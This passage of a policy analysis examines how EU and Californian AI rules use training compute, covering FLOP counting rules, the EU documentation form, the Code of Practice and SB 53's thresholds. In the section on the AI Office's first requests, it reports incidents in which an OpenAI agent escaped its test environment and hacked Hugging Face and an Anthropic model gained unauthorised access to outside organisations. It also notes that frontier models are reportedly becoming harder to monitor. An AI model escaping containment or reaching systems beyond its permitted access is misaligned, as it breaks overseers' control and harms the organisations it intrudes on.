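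The Commission's test for when 6PD is safe to use also seems to contain a mistake. It treats a dense model as large enough if its number of parameters is much greater than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. Practically every language model passes, since even one with a billion parameters and a context of a million tokens would. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the Commission cites for the formula, instead compares one-twelfth of the context length with the width of the model's internal vectors, which is far smaller than the number of parameters. By that paper's arithmetic, for a model with vectors of 8,192 numbers, the computation that 6PD omits exceeds 30% of the estimate once training passages are longer than about 29,000 tokens. Developers usually do most of their pretraining on shorter passages, so the mistake may not matter much in practice.

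### The accepted error and the date of the estimate

The Commission accepts a compute estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and the provider must document its assumptions and uncertainties. The request for two significant figures implies somewhat more precision than this margin supports, as a reported 2.3 × 10^25 could stand for 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. Near the threshold, a provider could in good faith estimate a run of 1.25 × 10^25 as 0.97 × 10^25 and not report it.

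This imprecision matters little for predicting capability. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, 30% more compute, divided well between parameters and data, reduces the avoidable part of the loss by only about 5%. Not knowing the split between training stages or the developer's efficiency is likely to cause much bigger errors.

Providers should estimate their compute before the large pretraining run begins, since companies allocate their chips in advance and can usually tell how much compute they will use. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start when the estimate is made. The company that decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 May would have to notify the Commission by 4 May, whereas it would have had until 15 July to notify BIS.

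If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep tracking the model's compute throughout training and after release. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pretraining as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP therefore crosses the threshold if it adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning a year later. BIS's proposed rule had left unclear whether the compute from such stages should be added together.

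These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### When another company modifies the model

Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't. The new provider has to document only its own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

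The Commission made the limit relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute with a larger model. It admits that few modifications currently reach the limit.

The rule leaves a gap just above the threshold. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The resulting model has taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but neither company would have to notify the Commission. The first company's own total is under the threshold, and the second used only 22% of the original compute, so it is not a provider. The allowance also grows with the original model's compute. A company could modify a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using another 3 × 10^25, three times the amount that makes a new model presumptively risky, and remain outside the rules. The limit is indicative, so the Commission could still decide otherwise in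 such a case.

### Is compute a good enough filter?

Better counting makes totals more comparable, but it can't settle whether compute is the right thing to count. Researchers argued about that in 2024, around the time the Act became law.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, proposes using compute to choose which models to evaluate, and using the evaluations to determine which safeguards are necessary. The paper argues for starting with compute because capability tests require a trained model and considerable work, and a model's number of users is unknown until after its release. Companies can also express compute in a common unit, and outsiders can check it to some extent.

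The AI Act largely follows this division. According to the European Commission, a provider above the threshold must evaluate its model and then assess and mitigate the risks, so most of its safeguards depend on what it finds. Cybersecurity is the main exception, because every such provider must adequately protect its model and the computers that hold it.

Sara Hooker (2024), who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for fixed thresholds to work. Newer small models keep outperforming older large ones. Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024 with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which was seven months older and had 180 billion. It also took only about a fifth of the compute to train, as estimated by the 6ND shortcut.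 Hooker pointed out that a model can be improved after training, for example by giving it tools or more time to reason, with little or no addition to its training compute. Researchers are also bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale.

Much of this is consistent with Heim and Koessler's position. They treat compute as a first filter, which can be wrong about individual models, and they too want regulators to update thresholds and add other measures. Llama also came out seven months after Falcon and benefited from the progress made in between. Compute is a better guide when comparing models released at about the same time, which is mostly what regulators have to do.

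Hooker argues that a fixed threshold becomes a worse filter every year because it catches more ordinary models and misses more of the efficient ones. Hooker would prefer a threshold that is adjusted to the models being released, combined with an index of other signs of risk.

Heim and Koessler have the better argument about false positives, at least in the EU, where a provider can contest the presumption. Hooker's objection is stronger for models that fall below the threshold, because the Act's remedy for those is designation, which depends on somebody noticing them. Later studies also support Hooker's objection, having found that the link between compute and capability has weakened.

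### A threshold under review

In the first version of their paper, from April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028 (90% interval). They expected each year to add more models than the last. For 10^26 FLOP, the range was 45 to 148. They also tried a moving threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that this threshold would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which supports Hooker's preference if the aim is to keep the group small. The forecast extrapolates the growth of training compute, so it will be too high if developers find other ways to improve their models.

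Article 51 requires the European Commission to change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In an earlier Q&A, the Commission said it could adjust the figure or add further thresholds. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

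Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The Act targets models that match the most advanced ones, so as those use more compute, the threshold has to rise to keep distinguishing them from other models. If the aim is to catch a fixed danger, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Recital 111 cites algorithmic improvements as a reason to adjust the threshold but doesn't specify a direction.

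The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, while the criteria for systemic risk and energy reporting had lower priority, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months and that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold.

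The threshold had not changed by late 2026. The EU amended the AI Act that July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), but the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk still has 10^25 FLOP. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act changing the threshold or setting a method for measuring compute, though the Act allows both. It has adopted rules, available on EUR-Lex, for evaluating models and for proceedings that could lead to fines. A technical standard could also have set a counting method, but the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline since updated. Providers still count compute using the non-binding guidelines of July 2025.

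## What EU documentation asks about compute, parameters and data, 2024 to 2026

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP has to give the Commission its compute total, but can leave out the underlying parameter and token counts. Article 53 of the AI Act covers those figures and applies to general-purpose models of any size. It requires each provider to document its model for the authorities, inform companies that want to build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

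The Act exempts free and open-source models from the first two duties unless they carry systemic risk. With this exemption, the authorities lose little information about parameters, because anyone who downloads a model can count them, but nobody can determine the training compute or data from the finished weights.

### The minimum in the Act

The AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what the documentation for the authorities must contain. For every model that the duty covers, the provider has to record:

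- the architecture and the number of parameters;
- the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points, and how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned them;
- the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them;
- the computational resources used in training, for example in FLOP, and the training time; and
- the known or estimated energy consumption.

A data point is whatever unit the provider uses to count its data, such as a token or an image. The annex doesn't specify how precise any of these numbers must be, and it applies only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A provider working from the annex alone could arguably have written that it trained for three months on 10,000 chips and used several trillion tokens.

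Providers of models with systemic risk must add a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results. Where applicable, they must also describe their red-teaming, fine-tuning and alignment work, and how the system's software components fit together. Annex XI doesn't require evaluation results for other models. This makes it harder to relate training inputs to capability, because smaller models are far more numerous and would supply most of the cases. Public benchmark scores can fill part of the gap.

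Companies that build on a model get less information. The list on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page includes the architecture, the number of parameters, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type, provenance and curation of the data. It omits compute, training time, energy and the number of data points. A company building a customer-service tool has little use for these figures, but it needs to know how much text the model can take in.

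### The Model Documentation Form

The EU's Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, turns both annexes into a single form. Companies that sign the Code's transparency chapter commit to having all the information on the form ready when they place a model on the market. They must keep it up to date and store earlier versions for ten years after the model is placed on the market, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page. They can use their own layout.

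For each field, the *Model Documentation Form* has tick boxes for three recipients. The AI Office is the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. National competent authorities supervise AI products in each member state. Downstream providers are the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. These are the main fields about training and computation:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
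|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | The same range |
| Size of the training, testing and validation data, with the unit | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Wall-clock days and hardware days, at least one significant figure each | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
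| Method of counting compute | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Training energy in megawatt-hours, with the method | At least two significant figures, or "N/A" | Same as the AI Office | Nothing |
| Inference compute on a benchmark task | At least two significant figures, with the task and hardware | Same as the AI Office | Nothing |
| Training stages and techniques | About 400 words | About 400 words | Nothing |
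| Reasons for the main training choices | About 200 words | About 200 words | Nothing |
| Architecture | About 20 words | About 20 words | About 20 words |
| Types and sources of data | Tick boxes | Tick boxes | Tick boxes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | About 300 words | About 300 words | Nothing |

Wall-clock days are the length of the training period, and hardware days are the number of chips multiplied by the days each one ran. The form's example lists 90 wall-clock days, 400,000 hardware days on Nvidia A100 chips and 200,000 hardware days on the faster H100. If those figures described a single run, it would have used about 6,700 chips on average.

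The AI Office gets a much more precise compute figure than national authorities do. If a provider reports 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the AI Office knows that the provider's estimate lies between 2.35 and 2.45 × 10^25 (the estimate itself may be further off, since the Commission accepts an error of 30%). A national authority would see only 10^25, which could describe a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP or one trained with three times as much. The form doesn't specify whether to round 9 × 10^24 up to 10^25, so the authority may not know whether the model is above or below the EU threshold.

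Rounding the amount of data to one significant figure is nearly as imprecise when the first digit is small. An entry of 1 × 10^13 tokens covers anything from 9.5 to 15 trillion.

The parameter ranges run from "1–500M" to "over 1T". They are fairly informative for small models but much less so for large ones, since a model with 110 billion parameters falls in the same range as one with 490 billion, and the top range has no upper limit. Annex XII requires providers to give downstream companies the "number of parameters", and the drafters evidently thought a range was enough. The Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance.

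National authorities mostly need the form to check high-risk systems that one company has built on another's model, such as software that screens job applicants. They can do that without an exact count of FLOP. It is odd, though, that they get energy use to two significant figures but compute only to its order of magnitude, because energy use rises with compute and gives a fair idea of it.

### Missing figures

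The numerical fields leave gaps even in the information the AI Office receives. The parameter field records only the total, so the provider of a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, would enter 1.0 × 10^12. The provider might mention the active parameters in its 100-word description of the design, but no field requires the number. The AI Office may be able to estimate it indirectly from the inference benchmark.

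The data field covers the size of the data set, regardless of how many times a developer trains on it. Four passes over 10 trillion tokens amount to 40 trillion tokens of training, but the entry would still be 1.0 × 10^13. The entry also depends on how the provider splits text into tokens.

The form has a single field for compute, and providers don't have to separate pretraining from reinforcement learning. It doesn't specify whether to enter the Commission's narrow total, used for the 10^23 line, or its cumulative total, used for the 10^25 threshold. Providers must describe their counting method, which should show which total they used.

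A careful provider could fill most of these gaps in its 400 words on the training process, but the form's sample answer shows that much less detail would be enough. The sample describes a model trained to predict the next word in one pass over a large body of text, then trained on a set of human preferences in ten passes. It omits the number of tokens and operations for both stages.

A provider that trained on private synthetic data ticks a box and describes the models that generated the data, which makes distillation easier to spot. This is useful because the official compute total leaves out the training of those models. A separate "model dependencies" field covers only existing models that the provider has modified or fine-tuned.

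### A file that stays with the provider

Signatories complete the documentation but send it to the AI Office only on request. The Office must state a legal basis and a purpose, and can request only items that are "strictly necessary" for its tasks at the time. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Downstream providers receive the items intended for them without asking, and signatories normally have 14 days to answer their requests for further information.

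The form therefore does not create a standing dataset. For a model above 10^25 FLOP, the compute total is the only one of these figures that the provider must send to the Commission without being asked. For a smaller model, the Commission may never see any of them.

The AI Office could still assemble a dataset later, since signatories have to keep the figures for ten years, but it would need a legal reason to ask every provider for them. One possible reason is the review of the 10^25 threshold, which would benefit from evidence on how compute, parameters and data relate to capability. A provider could object that a statistical study isn't strictly necessary for supervising its own model, and that objection seems to be untested.

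Because the AI Office requests figures only when it needs them, it doesn't have to guard a store of every developer's training details or collect forms that would go unread. But an official has to suspect something before asking. BIS's proposed rule had the opposite weakness. It would have required companies to report every quarter, but with no fixed fields for parameters or data.

### The draft form and the trade-secret objection

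The drafters settled some of the levels of precision late. In March 2025, Oliver and Bommasani presented an earlier version of the form in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on behalf of the transparency working group. That version already had both an exact parameter count and a set of ranges, but only one level of precision for compute and data.

| | March 2025 draft | Final form and Code, July 2025 |
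|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Two significant figures for the AI Office, order of magnitude for national authorities |
| Number of data points | Two significant figures | Two for the AI Office, one for national authorities |
| Training time | Days, to one significant figure | Days for the AI Office, a range for national authorities |
| Description of the training process | About 200 words | About 400 words |
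| Evaluations and red-teaming of models with systemic risk | On the form, unless already in the Model Report | In the Code's safety and security chapter |
| Storage of old versions | Ten years after the model leaves the market | Ten years after it enters the market |

The AI Office lost no precision on compute, parameters or data. The removal of the evaluation section is a bigger loss for anyone studying capability. Under the draft form, a provider would have recorded its training inputs and at least some of its test results in one document. Providers now record them in separate documents, with different rules about who sees each one and when.

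*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, responds to the code's December 2024 second draft. It says that asking for "granular parameter counts" and details of training infrastructure and energy use is disproportionate and creates security vulnerabilities. It also warns that answering the questions about data could expose trade secrets, and recommends bands or categories instead of precise counts.

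Part of this complaint is weak. Annex XI of the AI Act already lists parameters, data points, computational resources and energy, which undercuts the paper's claim that the drafters went beyond the Act. The paper also doesn't explain how an attacker would use a parameter count.

The worry about trade secrets is more serious. A competitor who knew a model's parameter count, training tokens and compute would know a lot about how its developer trained it and what it costs to run. This is a good reason to keep the figures from rivals, some of whom may also be downstream providers, but a weaker reason to keep them from the regulator. Article 78 of the Act requires the regulator's staff to keep the information confidential and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. Leaks are still possible, and the risk grows with the number of offices that hold the figures, which may be why authorities in 27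 countries get less precise ones.

Bands would also have made the AI Office's job hard. It can't tell from an order of magnitude whether a model has crossed 10^25 FLOP, and it can't check a compute estimate against a parameter range that spans a factor of five. The final form in effect adopts the industry paper's bands for everyone except the AI Office, the only body that has to enforce the threshold.

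### The public summary of training content

The only one of these documents that the public gets to see is the summary of training content. Providers have to publish it on their websites by the time the model enters the EU market, using a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers the data from all training stages, but the provider gives the amount only as one of three ranges for each type of data:

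| Type of data | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Less than 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | More than 10 trillion |
| Images | Less than 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Audio or video | Less than 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | More than 1 million |

The middle range for text spans a factor of 10,000 and includes both Gopher and Chinchilla. The top range would include the Commission's example of a tiny model, which has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, along with any frontier model trained on as much text. A provider can instead give an approximate size in another unit, and can leave out data sets that keep changing.

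To protect trade secrets, the Commission chose ranges and doesn't require the exact mix of sources. Open Future, a European think tank, had published its own blueprint for the template, which called for precise figures on the size and composition of data sets. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it complains that the AI Office settled for broad ranges.

The ranges are close to useless for estimating capability, but the Commission mainly wants the summary to help people, especially copyright holders, exercise their legal rights. A newspaper that wants to know whether a developer copied its articles learns more from the list of scraped websites than from an exact token count. The list must include the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

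Another part of the template is more helpful because it can show outsiders that a small model was trained on the output of a much stronger one. A provider that trained on the output of another company's model must name that model if it is on the market. It must also give some information about any unreleased model of its own that it used this way.

In early 2026, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found no training data summaries from leading developers, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that had failed to use the required template. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about their data elsewhere. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* points out that three companies had released new models without a proper summary even though they had signed the Code. Only older models have until August 2027 to comply.

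### Model Reports and forecasts

The Code's safety and security chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk. They have to send the AI Office a Model Report before release, without waiting for a request, and update it as the risks change. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the report documents how the provider identified, analysed and reduced the risks, how the model behaves, and what external evaluators did.

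The report gives less space to training. The Code calls for a high-level description of the model's architecture, capabilities, training method and data, and of how these differ from the provider's other models. It has no numerical fields for parameters, tokens or compute. A comparison with the provider's last model could still be useful, for instance if it showed that the new model has the same pretraining but much more reinforcement learning.

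The AI Office will therefore routinely receive evidence of what each of these models can do, but must request the fuller evaluation records.

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing plan for managing systemic risk. The plan must divide risks into measurable tiers, which the provider can define by its models' capabilities, and include at least one tier that none of its models has reached. The provider must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and explain its assumptions. It can base this estimate on forecasting methods, expert surveys or professional judgement.

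Suppose a provider's current model can help a trained biologist with dangerous work but is of little use to a novice. If helping a novice is the next tier, the provider has to estimate when one of its models will reach that tier. This is the closest the EU rules come to requiring providers to predict dangerous capabilities, and it rightly concerns a particular ability rather than a general score.

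The forecast still falls well short of capability prediction, because it is about a date and a provider can make it without relating training inputs to test results. Two companies can also define their tiers differently, which makes their forecasts hard to compare. The Code requires providers to review the whole Framework at least once a year, but it doesn't seem to require them to publish how accurate their earlier forecasts were. The AI Office could keep that record itself, because signatories must send it the unredacted Framework and every update within five business days of confirming them. After a few years, it would know which companies' forecasts tend to be wrong.

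Compute has a modest role in this chapter, as one way to decide when to test a model. Between full risk assessments, providers run lighter evaluations at trigger points that they choose and justify. They can define these points by training compute, time, stage of development or how many people have access to the model. For example, a provider might run automated tests each time a model's training compute doubles, then use the results to decide what to do next.

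When judging whether a risk is acceptable, providers must also leave a safety margin for abilities that appear only after the assessment and for tests that missed some of what the model can do. Neither the form nor the summary makes a similar allowance for errors in its own figures, apart from the description of how the provider estimated compute and energy.

### Who signed the Code

About 26 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, had signed the EU's AI Code of Practice by 1 August 2025 (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

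In April 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 companies that had signed the whole Code. By September, the Commission listed 21. Eight little-known firms were no longer listed, and one had joined. All the large American signatories remained, including Anthropic. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, were on neither list.

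Companies that haven't signed must still comply with Article 53 and Annex XI, but they don't have to use the form's fields or its significant figures. xAI and Meta could document their models in another format, which might make their figures hard to compare with other companies'. For companies that do sign, AGORA's copy of the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) warns that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

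### The first requests for information

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. He takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have worked out whether their models carry systemic risk and to have their documentation ready. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their safety duties.

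Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers of the most advanced models prevent theft of those models, what access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also contacted more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the summary of their training data.

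These requests followed security incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

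In November the Commission contacted both companies again. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

None of these accounts mentions training compute, parameter counts or the size of data sets. The requests don't appear to be public, and a general question about documentation could have covered all three, so the AI Office may already have some of the figures. Its priorities are understandable, because a regulator has more urgent things to find out than the number of training tokens after a model has broken into another company's computers.

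Uuk reports that three non-profit groups, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to EU leaders arguing that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including compute use and evaluation results. For compute, the hardware days on the form would be a sensible place to start, because an inspector could compare them with the records of the data centre where the chips ran.

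## California's frontier transparency law, 2025

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses training compute to determine which models and companies it covers, but it doesn't require anyone to report the figure. California officials therefore have no reported total to question, while an EU official who doubts a provider's total can ask how the provider counted it.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act on 29 September 2025. It had passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). An earlier, stricter version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly independent audits from 2030 and let the Attorney General update the definition of a foundation model.

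### Whom the Act covers

The Act, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its scope with four definitions:

- A foundation model has learned from broad data, is built for general rather than specialised output, and can be adapted to many different tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the figure from the rescinded federal order.
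- A frontier developer has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Unlike the federal order, the Act has no condition about parameters.

The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning therefore counts as a frontier model, a case that BIS's proposed rule had left unclear.

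The answer changes if one company does the pretraining and another does the reinforcement learning. The finished model has still taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has used 10^26 itself. On a literal reading of the Act, the model is a frontier model but neither company is a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish anything about it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the second company would become a provider because it used half as much compute as the original training, more than the one-third threshold.

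The Act has no other counting rules. It doesn't specify whether a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one operation or two, or whether to include operations used to generate synthetic data or to recalculate intermediate results to save memory. Recalculation alone could determine whether the Act covers a model. A run of 8 × 10^25 operations by the 6ND shortcut could come to almost 1.07 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold, if the developer counts every operation its chips performed. Both counts seem defensible.

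The revenue test is easier to apply, but it uses the previous year's revenue. A start-up whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only in 2028. Until then, it has fewer duties and is not subject to the Act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which apply only to large frontier developers.

### The transparency report

Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must contain:

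1. the developer's website;
2. a way for people to contact the developer;
3. the model's release date;
4. the languages it supports;
5. the kinds of output it supports, such as text or images;
6. its intended uses; and
7. any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more things:

1. its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
2. the results of those assessments;
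3. the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved; and
4. the other steps it took to follow its "frontier AI framework", the safety plan that the Act requires it to publish.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

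Neither list includes training compute, parameter count or the amount of training data. A developer could cover the first seven items in half a page, and none would help estimate what the model can do. The results of the risk assessments are far more useful because they are direct evidence about dangerous abilities. But each developer chooses its own tests and capability thresholds and has to publish only a summary, so results from two companies may be hard to compare.

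The framework must address ten topics, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents, but none concerns training inputs. Unlike the EU Code, the Act doesn't require developers to estimate when their models will reach the next level of danger.

In its findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by frontier developers. Training compute would have been one of the few objective numbers they could report, and developers already have to estimate it to know whether the Act applies to them.

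The trade secret concerns raised about the EU's form are a reasonable argument for leaving compute out of public reports, but a weaker one for leaving it out of confidential filings. California already has a channel for such filings.

### Redactions and internal use

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The office must allow access only to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

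The quarterly summaries are valuable because a company may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The Act doesn't require a transparency report until deployment, which it defines as making the model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. The quarterly summary may therefore be all that the state receives about an unreleased model. The Act doesn't prescribe the summary's contents, so the company can leave out the model's compute and even how the model compares with its predecessor.

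Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The report that the law requires has no field for training compute, so a developer can leave the number out without explaining the omission or keeping a record. If there were such a field, a developer that wanted to keep the number secret would have to redact it, give a reason, and keep the number on file.

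### Can an outsider tell whether the Act covers a model?

A published transparency report doesn't establish that the Act covers a model. The Act lets developers put the required information in a system card or model card, the document that usually accompanies a new model, and companies also publish these cards for models the Act doesn't cover. A missing card is also weak evidence that a model isn't covered, since the developer may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its model is below 10^26 operations.

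Outsiders can make their own estimate if the developer volunteers the inputs. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model whose weights anyone can download. As Willison (2026) reports, it has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active, and the company trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The usual shortcut gives

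C ≈ 6 × 4.1 × 10^10 × 4.5 × 10^13 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

This is about a ninth of California's threshold and slightly above the EU's. Reinforcement learning would have had to use eight times as much compute as pretraining for the Act to cover Inkling. Someone who knew only the total number of parameters would have calculated 2.6 × 10^26 operations and wrongly concluded that the Act covered Inkling.

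Anthropic's Claude models are harder to assess, because the company doesn't appear to publish their parameter or token counts. Anthropic had referred readers to its system cards for the dates when it collected its training data, but Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, searched the Claude Opus 4.7 card and couldn't find them. Neither the Inkling card nor the Opus 4.7 card seems to state a total for training compute. A reader can work out Inkling's total to within perhaps a factor of two, but would have to guess Opus 4.7's from indirect evidence such as the model's price and speed.

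The state also has limited means of finding out how much compute a company used. The Act doesn't require a company to notify anyone when it starts a training run above 10^26 operations, and it doesn't specifically authorize any agency to request a compute count. The Attorney General could presumably obtain one in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation.

An employee might supply that reason. The Act protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that their company has broken the law. Some of these staff probably know roughly how much compute was used to train a model.

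### The yearly review of definitions

The legislature expected its definitions to become outdated, so section 22757.14 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The aim is to keep them focused on models and developers at the frontier, and on well-resourced frontier developers. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of agency reports, lists the first recommendations as due on 1 January 2027.

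The department has to take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations, aligning with any definition in a federal law or regulation as far as the Act's purposes allow;
- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before they train or deploy a model that the definition will apply to them;
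- how simple it is to determine whether the definition applies; and
- whether people outside the company can verify the answer.

Training compute can be determined early. It is also a fairly simple measure, except near the threshold, where the lack of counting rules matters. It is hard for outsiders to verify, at least while developers can keep both the total and the inputs used to calculate it private.

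A threshold based on benchmark scores would have roughly the opposite strengths. Anyone with access to a released model could test it, but its developer couldn't be sure of the score before training. Combining the two thresholds might work better than using either alone, though the rule would be more complicated.

The easiest way to make the present definition verifiable would be to keep it and require developers to report their compute and how they counted it. The Act requires the department to make recommendations only about definitions (section 22757.14), though the department seems free to suggest a new reporting duty as well.

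As in the EU, it is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall, and the question became relevant during 2026 as developers reached the frontier with less compute. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, but left those to future legislation.

Any change will be slow. The legislature has to adopt the department's recommendations before they take effect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says that amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, and required the yearly report instead. A bill that followed the first recommendations and passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The European Commission, by contrast, can change its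 threshold by delegated act.

### California's training-data law

A separate California law, AB 2013, does require developers to disclose the amount of data. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to publish a summary of their training data, regardless of how much compute they used. The law covers systems released since 2022, with a few exemptions for uses such as national defence. One of the summary's twelve items is the number of data points, "which may be in general ranges" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). The law doesn't define the ranges or the unit, and Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) found no official guidance on how much detail is enough.

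The first disclosures were correspondingly vague. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives only a combined figure for all its systems, "trillions of tokens". Anthropic's statement, as quoted by Johnston, gives "billions of tokens" for its Claude models.

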